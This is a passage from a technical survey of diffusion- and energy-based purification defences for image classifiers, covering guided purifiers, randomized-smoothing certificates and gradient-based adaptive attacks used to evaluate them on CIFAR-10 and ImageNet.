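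But repeated rounds also approach full mixing. With a perfect model, a round of noising and denoising leaves the learned density unchanged, so repeated rounds form a Markov chain with that density as its steady state. The output eventually loses the input's class, as a Langevin sampler's does. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) observed the start of this in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, where accuracy fell once they used too many rounds.

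### Guidance by the attacked image

Wang and colleagues wanted to use more noise without losing the subject of the image. Their method, GDMP, pulls the sample towards the input during the reverse process. At each step, it noises the attacked image x_a to the current level t and shifts the sample by an amount proportional to

−s(t) · ∇D(x(t), x_a(t))

Here D is either the mean squared difference or the negative of structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The attacked image differs only slightly from the clean one, so staying close to it should preserve the content.

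Wang and colleagues recognised that this guidance also preserves the attack, so they made its strength s(t) proportional to the ratio of noise to attack in x_a(t). The guidance is strong while noise covers the attack and weakens as the noise fades.

The noise hides less of the attack than this reasoning assumes, because the sampler receives a new noised copy of the attacked image at every step. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) is an extreme case because its sampler starts from pure noise and gets all its information about the input from the guidance. In a run of 1,000 steps, the sampler receives 500 copies before the noise level drops to 0.5. In the clearest of them, a full 8/255 attack produces a shift of only one standard deviation. But the noise is independent across copies, so it partly cancels when they are combined. Together they contain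 as much information about the attack as a single copy with a shift of about 9 standard deviations, which is nearly as much as an image noised to t* = 0.1. The sampler may not use all of this information, but the high noise level no longer guarantees that it is gone.

Wang and colleagues reported good results on CIFAR-10. Against an attack on the classifier alone, four rounds of 36 steps scored 88.7% without guidance and 90.1% with it. Under BPDA with EOT, two rounds of 50 steps scored about 80%. Lee and Kim then tested the guidance with gradients taken through the purifier itself, using fewer and longer denoising steps to save memory:

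| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improved accuracy on clean images but lowered it under the strongest attack. Guidance with structural similarity preserved clean images best and was by far the easiest to attack. Accuracy under BPDA was almost the same in all three cases, so an evaluator who relied on BPDA would have recommended structural similarity for its better clean accuracy.

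Nie and colleagues had seen a hint of the same problem in their Langevin comparison. That sampler included a pull towards the attacked image, and the weakest of the six strengths they tried, which differed by factors of ten, worked best. *MimicDiffusion* (2023) likewise argues that the perturbation keeps steering a guided run away from the path a clean image would have followed. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used the version of GDMP without guidance in its comparison.

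### Guidance by the classifier's confidence

COUP, the confidence-guided method of Zhang and colleagues, does not pull the sample directly towards the input. It has no noising stage, so its only protection comes from the randomness and denoising of the reverse process.

To show how guidance helps, Zhang and colleagues examined 14 images on which the unguided purifier had failed. Without guidance, confidence in the true class fell gradually and then collapsed after about 90 steps. With guidance, it rose at the start, and the images ended in the correct class. However, the attacks had targeted the unguided purifier, so the test shows only that guidance can correct the classification of an image attacked with another system in mind. This is much easier than resisting an attack made for the guided purifier.

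A second experiment tested the effect of an unreliable classifier. The data came from two Gaussian classes centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. All 100,000 runs started at 0.2, with a rapidly oscillating error added to the classifier to imitate its sensitivity to small changes. Guidance made a change of class less likely when the error was small, but it became unreliable when the error was large, and adversarial examples are designed to cause large errors.

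COUP's 73.1% under AutoAttack relied on the same approximate gradients that Nie and colleagues had used for DiffPure. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists COUP at 41.7% under PGD with EOT and exact gradients, and DiffPure at 42.2% with a larger classifier. The advantage of more than two points that Zhang and colleagues reported for COUP therefore does not appear under the stronger attack, although the different classifiers prevent a clean comparison.

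*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses a robust classifier for guidance instead of an ordinary one, which should make the guidance harder to mislead. But robust classifiers usually come from adversarial training, which purification was supposed to make unnecessary.

### NADD: much more noise and a correction that stops

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses far more noise than DiffPure. Its diffusion model adds noise without shrinking the image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 16. On the same scale, DiffPure's t* = 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.34, and NADD's noise level is equivalent to t* = 0.74. At that level, a full 8/255 attack shifts the noised image by only 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, and the total variation distance between the noised clean and attacked images is about 0.09.

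So much noise would normally change the picture. In the paper's example of a panda photograph, an ordinary diffusion model had trouble with details such as a bamboo stick once the noise reached a standard deviation of 4, and at 16 the panda was no longer recognisable. NADD restores the content with what Nguyen and colleagues call a ring proximity correction. It adds a random vector u to the input x_a to get a target x_a + u, and each reverse step mixes the diffusion model's update with a move towards this target. The length of u is drawn from a fixed range, so the targets form a ring around the input. This is meant to keep the result close enough to the input to preserve its class, but too far away to rebuild the attack.

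The ring can hide very little of the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend an outer radius of about 0.5 to 0.6, while a full 8/255 attack has a length of 3.48, or 1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Because u is spread over 3,072 values, it changes each by only about 0.01, so the target contains the attack almost unchanged.

NADD's protection appears to come mainly from stopping the correction before denoising ends. The correction weakens as the noise falls and stops at a standard deviation of 0.585, after which the diffusion model continues alone. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the correction on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping the correction earlier raised robust accuracy against per-pixel attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images.

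This is the same trade-off that t* controls in DiffPure. A standard deviation of 0.585 corresponds to t* = 0.17, close to Lee and Kim's best level. Consistent with this, raising the initial noise from 0.5 to as much as 32 hardly affected accuracy on clean images. The correction must therefore have been restoring the class, and its target also contains the attack.

The paper proves that the corrected sample stays within a chosen distance of the input with high probability. For a radius of 1 and the number of steps used in the paper, the theorem requires correction weights above 0.99, so each step would move the sample almost all the way to the target. The theorem also bounds the distance from the input, which is the adversarial image when there is an attack.

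The experimental results are nevertheless better than those of earlier diffusion purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues' method, NADD, needs at most 38 reverse steps, few enough to compute full gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 90.2% on clean images, 59.5% under PGD with EOT and 71.1% under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim's eight rounds had reached 55.8% under PGD with EOT. NADD takes 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 47 seconds for the eight rounds.

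On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report a record 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and quote 42.2% for Lee and Kim. But the Lee and Kim figure comes from PGD with EOT, which is usually the stronger attack on diffusion purifiers, so the two figures don't show which method is more robust.

### AMRM-Pure: repairing the relations between patches

Dou and colleagues use a purifier with no noise level. It is a masked reconstruction model, which divides an image into patches, hides some of them and predicts the hidden ones from the rest. The model uses attention, which weights each visible patch by its relevance to the hidden one. In a clean picture of a roll of tape with holes, the model filled in a hidden hole using a similar hole and the surrounding patches. In the attacked copy, it gave high weights to distant patches with different colours and shapes. Reconstruction error rose along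 with this change in the weights, even for small attacks.

AMRM-Pure therefore changes the input to make the hidden patches easier to predict. Writing L(x) for the reconstruction error, it repeats

x ← clip(x − λ · sign(∇L(x)))

The step has the same form as PGD, but it lowers an error instead of raising one. The clipping keeps the total change small.

The method never discards the attacked image, so it does not need guidance that would reintroduce the attack. Its output must stay within a small distance of the input, as in Du and Mordatch's early energy-based purifier, which confined its output to a box around the input. The defence works if lowering the reconstruction error also undoes the attack. An attacker who knows this can look for an image whose patches fit together well but that the classifier still misclassifies.

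Dou and colleagues tested two reconstruction models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD with 200 steps and 20 runs per gradient. The simpler one, a masked autoencoder, scored 88.6% on clean images and 40.5% under attack. MaskDiT, which combines masking with diffusion, scored 92.0% and 50.6%. Fine-tuning MaskDiT with a classification loss raised these figures to 93.1% and 62.1%, the highest robust accuracy in their comparison of purifiers, but the fine-tuned purifier no longer learns independently of labels. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned version scored 69.9% on clean images and 29.9% under attack.

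The attack may have been weaker than described. Dou and colleagues computed exact gradients, but the sign function in their update has a derivative of zero everywhere except at its jump. An exact derivative of the update as written therefore treats each step as the identity function for every pixel that clipping doesn't change. That makes the attack equivalent to BPDA, which overestimated GDMP's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Replacing the sign with a smooth function when computing gradients would give a harder test of the 62.1% figure.

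## What can be proved about adding noise and removing it

Tests with attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while randomized smoothing gives a lower limit that holds against every attack of a given size. Randomized smoothing also makes the forgetting argument rigorous for a system that starts by adding Gaussian noise to the image. With enough noise, no later denoiser or classifier can reliably tell a clean image from its attacked copy.

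### The certified radius

Let f be any system that takes an image and returns a class. It may include a denoiser, and it may be random. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when the defender adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value:

g(x) = argmax over c of Pr[f(x + ε) = c], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the following theorem. If f returns class c for noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then g(x + δ) = c for every change δ of Euclidean length less than

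R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. Noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two Gaussians with the same spread, whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart. All the defender knows about f is that it answers c on a set of noisy images with probability p under the first Gaussian. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, the set that loses the most probability when the centre moves is a half-space. Its boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, in the direction of the attack. Under the second Gaussian, this set has probability

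Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The total variation bound gives a smaller radius. With σ = 0.5, it certifies 0.52 instead of 0.64 at p = 0.9, and 0.66 instead of 1.16 at p = 0.99. Earlier proofs, which *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces to differential privacy and Rényi divergence, also gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that can be certified if the defender knows only f's class probabilities.

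Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a lower bound from many noisy runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all 100,000 runs agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 runs the limit is 3.2σ.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

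The theorem holds for any f, but it is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images, which loses the main advantage of purification: it can protect a classifier already in use without retraining it.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a trained denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. A denoiser trained without access to the classifier raised it to 31%, and they used such denoisers to certify four commercial image-recognition services.

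The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, which the defender added and whose distribution is known. It does not have to find or remove the attack, because the proof covers any perturbation within the radius. A better denoiser raises p and so enlarges the radius.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a published diffusion model as the denoiser and a published classifier, and trained neither. To match the noise that the diffusion model was trained on, they choose the noise level at which

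(1 − α)/α = σ²

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. They multiply the noisy image by √α and ask the network once for its best estimate of the clean image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best.

DiffPure runs the whole reverse process instead of taking a single estimate. At σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues found that this gave sharper pictures with invented details, which the classifier recognised less often than the blurry one-step estimates. Each reverse step adds fresh noise and so can only lose information about the original. At σ = 1, a multi-step sampler that adds no noise raised a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 53.8%, from 35.8% with the single step.

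### DensePure and later certificates

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, kept the random reverse process but ran it 40 times on each noisy image, with 10 steps per run, and took a majority vote. They proved that an exact reverse process started from an input x_a, scaled by √α but with no noise added, draws its output x from a density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / 2σ²)

The first factor favours likely images, and the second favours images close to the input. As σ grows, the second factor flattens and the output approaches a fresh sample from p, which is full mixing.

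Xiao and colleagues also worked out when the most probable output has the right class. If two candidate images are equally likely under p, the one closer to the input is the more probable output. If their densities differ, the one with the higher density gains an advantage proportional to σ². With too much noise, the most probable output can therefore be a common kind of image even when the input is much closer to a rarer one.

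Voting improved certified accuracy, but each noisy copy needs 400 network evaluations, so a certificate based on 10,000 copies needs 4 million. Voting can also reinforce mistakes. In ImageNet tests at σ between 1 and 2, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that increasing the number of votes from one to five raised DensePure's certified accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues returned to the single denoising step and fine-tuned the classifier instead. The denoiser misjudges part of the noise and leaves an error in the image. They searched for noise that makes this error as confusing to the classifier as possible, then trained the classifier on the results. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius.

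| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| One diffusion step, nothing retrained (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure (2022) | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| One diffusion step, fine-tuned classifier (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, their method certified 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 37.4% for DensePure.

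Other kinds of certificate still give lower certified accuracy on ImageNet than the diffusion-based methods. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output cannot change by more than the input does, which gives a certificate without noise or repeated runs. Their largest network, with 2 billion parameters, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower.

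### One noise level does not suit every radius

A larger σ allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 with the one-step method of Carlini and colleagues. The second column gives the DiffPure noise level t* that hides the image as much as σ does.

| σ | Equivalent t* | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.75 |
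|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.2σ for 10,000 runs.

Sun and colleagues therefore use a network to choose σ separately for each image. An attacker could try to change that choice, so they smooth and certify this network too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. They checked the proofs in the proof language Lean. After fine-tuning, the system certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 8.8% at radius 1.75, and took about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing. It removes the need to choose between small and large radii in advance, though it does not beat the best fixed σ at every radius.

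### From Euclidean radius to pixel budgets

Most attacks on purifiers have a per-pixel budget instead of a Euclidean one. The radius of 0.64 covers a change of 2.9/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, it covers only 0.4/255, less than half a colour step. The next table gives the noise needed to certify common budgets if f is right on 99% of noisy copies.

| Images and budget | Length of a full attack | σ needed at p = 0.99 | Equivalent t* |
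|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 3.04 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 6.09 | 2.6 | 0.57 |

DiffPure's usual t* of 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.17. Even if 100,000 runs all agreed, the certified radius would be about 0.65, so the theorem cannot certify DiffPure against the 8/255 attacks researchers test it with.

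In the example of two Gaussian classes with centres 10 apart, the class mostly survived at t* = 0.34, but t* = 0.57 was in the middle of the transition where it was lost. Real classifiers lose accuracy at lower noise levels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius 0 was already down to 73.5% at σ = 0.5 and 48.0% at σ = 1, so few images can reach p = 0.99 at σ = 0.75. Lost class information explains only part of the drop, since the sampler without added noise recovered many correct answers from equally noisy images.

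Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% at radius 1.75, which is just large enough to cover a full 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10. Methods that certify per-pixel budgets directly do much better there. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists 35.3% for interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each activation can take, though that network is only 48.9% accurate on clean images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods that limit how fast a network's output can change as the clear leaders at this budget. The results are closer at 2/255, where the best direct method in the 2025 list certified 62.7%. DensePure certified 64.6% at radius 0.5, which covers that budget.

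On ImageNet, a radius of 3.0 covers perturbations of slightly less than 2/255. With σ = 1 and 10,000 runs, no image can have a certified radius above 3.2, so these systems certify nothing at 4/255. NADD's 44.2% at 4/255 was measured only against the attacks that its developers tried.

### Limits in high dimension

Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind cannot remove the problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) considered any noise distribution D that protects every classifier whose top class leads by more than a margin m. They proved that shifting D by any allowed attack v changes it by a total variation distance of at most m. If the distance were larger, the attack could change the prediction of some classifier whose lead exceeds m.

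For attacks that change each of d pixel values by at most b, they derived

E‖η‖² ≥ (b²d² / 800) · (1 − m) / m²

where η is the noise. The average variance per pixel value must therefore grow in proportion to d, and the noise itself in proportion to √d. Gaussian smoothing has the same growth, so certifying a Euclidean radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about Gaussian noise.

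The theorem describes how the required noise grows with image size, but its constant is small. For a 4/255 attack on an ImageNet image and a margin of 0.5, it requires noise of only about 0.3 per pixel value, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs 9. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a distribution that needs less noise than a Gaussian at a fixed image size, but it doesn't show that one exists.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise eventually drowns out the image. But Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224-pixel image produces a 32-pixel image and divides the noise by 7, so the required σ of 2.6 becomes 0.37. Many CIFAR-10 images are still recognisable at that level. The noise would mainly destroy the fine detail that the extra pixels provide, and that detail probably matters more for distinguishing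 the 1,000 classes of ImageNet than the ten of CIFAR-10.

The impossibility results also assume that the defender uses only the class probabilities under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that such methods cannot certify useful accuracy at per-pixel radii that shrink more slowly than 1/√d, and suggests collecting more information about the classifier to overcome this limit. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double sampling as another possible solution.

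### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers every change shorter than R, however the attacker found it. The theorem requires that f receive only the noisy image, so it does not apply to purifiers that use the original input again during denoising, such as GDMP and NADD.

The guarantee does not cover larger changes, even ones a person would find harmless. A sticker of 10 × 10 pixels that changes every value beneath it by half the range has a length of 8.7, far beyond any radius reported here. An attack outside the radius may still fail, because the worst-case f in the proof is linear and a real network may resist much longer changes.

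Within the radius, as with the total variation bound, the theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right.

An attacker may also be able to make the system abstain. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues answers only if one class clearly leads among the noisy runs. On unattacked ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 runs and 1% with 10,000. If p is 0.9, an attack of 90% of the certified radius can reduce the top class's probability to 0.55. The smoothed classifier's answer doesn't change, but a system that makes only 100 runs will often abstain.

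## Attackers who know the purifier

Certificates cover only small changes, so the evidence about purifiers at a budget of 8/255 comes from attacks. In the usual test, the attacker knows the classifier and the purifier but not the random numbers that the purifier will draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, a 2024 paper, also considers attackers who know those numbers. To find a good perturbation of 3,072 pixel values, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the whole purifier. If the gradient is poor, the attack fails on images that a better attack would break, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

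### Why the identity approximation fails

Computing a gradient through a sampler ordinarily means keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory. When Du and colleagues tried this on an energy-based purifier, they ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, a tenth of the defence's length. Earlier evaluators therefore used BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients.

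BPDA relies on the purified image resembling the original, but two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. In the Gaussian example, a 1,500-step run removes nearly all of a perturbation along a steep axis of the energy but leaves 93% of it along a flat one. Suppose the classifier's score is ten times as sensitive to changes along the steep axis as along the flat one. BPDA then puts nearly all of the perturbation along the steep axis, where the purifier removes it. An attacker with the exact gradient uses the flat axis and changes the score about ten times as much with a perturbation of the same Euclidean length.

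BPDA works better on simpler defences than on diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how several purifiers respond to clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression stayed close to the identity function, while diffusion purifiers made strong, structured changes.

### The adjoint method and the surrogate process

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with the adjoint method, which treats the reverse diffusion as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation from the purified image back to noise level t*. Memory use stays constant because the solver reconstructs the intermediate images as it goes. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in this reconstruction are small.

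In practice they seem to matter a great deal. Lee and Kim measured 74.4% robust accuracy for DiffPure using PGD with EOT and adjoint gradients. They then replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in far fewer steps, so the attacker can differentiate through it directly. Using these gradients to attack the full purifier lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%.

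The same approach exposed weaknesses in other defences. With the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues, accuracy under attack dropped from 66.9% with BPDA to 33.5%. With DISCO, which predicts each pixel's clean colour from its surroundings, it dropped from 47.2% to zero when Lee and Kim differentiated through the defence directly.

An inaccurate gradient can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence helps, as it did for SODEF, which is built on a differential equation. The underlying classifier was 53.7% accurate under AutoAttack. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but accuracy was 49.3% when it used direct gradients, so adding the defence had made the system easier to attack.

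Lee and Kim also found that putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust to the stronger attack. Accuracy under this attack fell from 69.0% without the purifier to 58.2% with t* = 0.1 and 53.0% with t* = 0.2. Nie and colleagues had found that the same combination improved robustness.

### DiffAttack

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, were concerned that gradients vanish or explode when backpropagated through a long purifier. They added a second objective at intermediate steps, which pushes each image in the reverse process away from the corresponding image in the forward process. They proved that this deviation is linked to errors in the estimated score, so increasing it tends to make the denoiser less accurate. To save memory, they recomputed the purifier one segment at a time.

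Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet, compared with earlier attacks. However, because of the added objective, the attacker no longer follows the gradient of the classification loss. An image can end up far from its intended path and still be classified correctly. Du and colleagues also note that DiffAttack uses the adjoint method for continuous-time diffusion models, so it has the same numerical weakness there.

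### Exact gradients by checkpointing

Checkpointing avoids the approximation by doing some of the work twice. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image and the noise at each step. Then, working back from the last step, the attacker recomputes each step, differentiates it, and multiplies the result into the gradient from the later steps. By the chain rule, the product is the exact gradient. Only the small amount of memory for the saved images and noise grows with the number of steps, and the running time roughly doubles.

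*ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing, many attack steps, and many purification runs per gradient. DiffPure with 100 random reverse steps scored 45.8%. A version that added no noise during the reverse steps scored 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one, so the 99 extra steps gave it no measurable protection against a correct gradient.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier checkpointing implementations they examined. In some, rounding made the recomputed steps call the score network at slightly different diffusion times from the original steps. Others ignored the gradient through guidance, which matters most for purifiers that start from pure noise and receive the input only as guidance. Recomputing a guided step with fresh noise also gives the wrong gradient.

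Kassis and colleagues found that standard attacks with corrected gradients outperformed attacks designed for diffusion purifiers, including DiffAttack. They argue that such attacks work by steering the score network away from natural images, so a purifier does not always return its input to them. Their theorem describes what the attacker optimises, but how often the attack succeeds has to be measured by experiment.

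### The MEFA tests

MEFA, a 2026 framework by Du and colleagues, extends checkpointing to the 1,500-step energy-based purifier and separates the search for attacks from the final scoring. The main tests used 510 CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 PGD steps. Du and colleagues averaged each gradient over 20 purification runs (attack replicates). They then saved the attacked images and reclassified each one by averaging over 50 new runs (defence replicates).

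They also re-ran earlier attacks on DiffPure with the same scoring. The next table compares their results with the figures first reported.

| Gradient used against DiffPure | First reported | Re-run with 50 runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Identity approximation (BPDA) | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | 91.7% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% | 61.6% |
| Surrogate process | 46.8% | 50.6% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | – | 41.8% |

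The adjoint re-run used a smaller sample than the others. Clean accuracy on that sample was 93.3%, so the attack had almost no effect. The adjoint attack took 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the exact method. The surrogate attack took about 4 minutes and came within 9 points of the exact result, which makes it a reasonable first test.

Exact gradients lowered robust accuracy for all three purifiers that Du and colleagues tested:

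| Purifier | Clean images | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time diffusion (VP-SDE, as in DiffPure) | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete-time diffusion (DDPM) | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model, 1,500 steps | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

With 510 images, the sampling error is about 4 points either way for the diffusion models. That is too small to affect the comparison with BPDA, but the gap between the two diffusion purifiers is less certain. Against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, accuracy with the three purifiers was 77.6%, 68.2% and 41.8%.

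On ImageNet, Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure at 4/255 with two classifiers. Accuracy fell to 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2, compared with the 40.9% and 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The new tests used only 100 images, so each of their figures could be off by 8 or 9 points. The drop is therefore much less certain for the WideResNet-50-2 than for the ResNet-50.

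Another test used discrete diffusion models trained on other datasets to protect CIFAR-10. One trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, kept 37.9% accuracy under attack with exact gradients, about the same as the model trained on CIFAR-10. One trained on pictures of food kept only 7.7%, although it was 82.8% accurate on clean images. A purifier can evidently leave unfamiliar images recognisable without protecting them. The food model may have learned to preserve kinds of variation that an attacker can exploit more easily in pictures of animals and vehicles.

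### Why the energy-based model needed retraining

The 6.1% comes from a new energy-based model that Du and colleagues trained. It has the same structure as the network Hill and colleagues tested in 2020, but uses smooth activation functions instead of leaky ReLU, a function made of two straight lines that meet at zero.

The change matters because a Langevin step already contains the gradient of the energy. Its derivative with respect to the image is

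I − (τ²/2)∇²U(x)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²U contains the second derivatives of the energy. A network built from straight pieces has second derivatives of zero everywhere except at the joins. Each step then has derivative I, and so does a run of any length. The exact gradient is the same as the BPDA gradient and contains no information about how the sampler treats different perturbations.

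The sampler does respond to perturbations, because the slope of the energy changes when an image crosses from one linear piece to the next. Ordinary differentiation doesn't capture these changes. The smooth activation rounds off the joins between pieces, which gives the network useful second derivatives.

Strictly speaking, Du and colleagues broke a close relative of the 2020 defence. The two networks performed similarly under BPDA. With the same adaptive step sizes and 50 runs per image, the smooth one scored 55.1% and the original 53.5%. Smoothing alone is therefore unlikely to have destroyed a robust defence. An attacker could also craft images using the smooth network and try them on the original, though they might not transfer.

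Hill and colleagues had noticed a related problem in 2020 with the earlier energy-based purifiers of Du and Mordatch and of Grathwohl and colleagues. Attacks that differentiated through the sampler did no better than attacks on the classifier alone, and sometimes did much worse. Hill and colleagues suspected that the second derivatives were obscuring the gradient.

### A successful attack shows that the sampler remembered

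If an attack changes the expected classifier's answer, this proves that the purified output still depended on the starting image. In the MEFA tests, with the energy-based purifier, the classifier labeled 431 of the 510 clean images correctly, but only 31 after the attack. For about 400 images, a perturbation within the budget still changed the label after 1,500 purification steps.

The original BPDA results had already shown some memory of this kind, and exact gradients on the smooth model revealed much more.

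A failed attack does not prove that purification removed the information about the starting image. On the smooth model, BPDA left 254 images correctly classified, but attacking the same purifier with exact gradients caused most of them to be misclassified. The purified images still contained information about the starting images that BPDA could not exploit. Losing that information would limit every attacker, not only those who rely on gradients that the purifier hides.

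### The argument from chaos

Hill and colleagues gave a second reason, besides forgetting, to expect long runs to protect the classifier. They argued that Langevin sampling with their model is chaotic, so small changes to the input grow until an attacker can no longer predict their effect. They measured this with the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

λ = lim (1/t) · log(|δX(t)| / |δX(0)|) as t → ∞

where δX(t) is the difference at time t between two runs that started almost at the same place. A positive exponent means that the difference grows exponentially. When they varied the strength of the Langevin noise, λ was about 0 for weak noise and positive for strong noise. The ordinary strength was just inside the chaotic range, close to where the model also produced its most realistic pictures.

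On this account, a BPDA attack fails because each small adjustment to the perturbation makes the sampler follow a very different path. Hill and colleagues suggested that other chaotic transformations might also make good defences.

But the exponent compares two runs that use the same noise, while forgetting depends on the distribution of outputs over all possible noise. In the Gaussian sampler at κ = 100, two runs with the same noise move closer together by 0.5% per step, so the exponent is negative, yet the sampler forgets its start quickly. Hill and colleagues state that the exponent cannot be below 0, but this example is an exception. By contrast, a chaotic transformation that is invertible and uses no noise pulls nearby images apart but never maps two images to the same output. The total variation distance between the clean and attacked outputs therefore stays at 1, and anyone who can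 run the transformation backwards can recover the perturbation.

Chaos can make an attack harder. The gradient may be huge and point in a different direction on each run, so the attacker has to average over many runs. Athalye and colleagues had warned about such exploding gradients in 2018. Against the smooth energy-based model, averaging 20 runs per gradient was enough to cut accuracy to 6.1%. Hill and colleagues measured the exponent on the original network, and the smooth one may be less chaotic, but a positive exponent for either network is not evidence that the sampler has removed the attack.

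### How too few runs distort the results

The number of purification runs affects how strong the attack is and how evaluators score it. With too few runs per gradient, the attacker follows random variation and the defence looks more robust than it is. Kassis and colleagues ran the purifications in parallel to use up to 128 per gradient.

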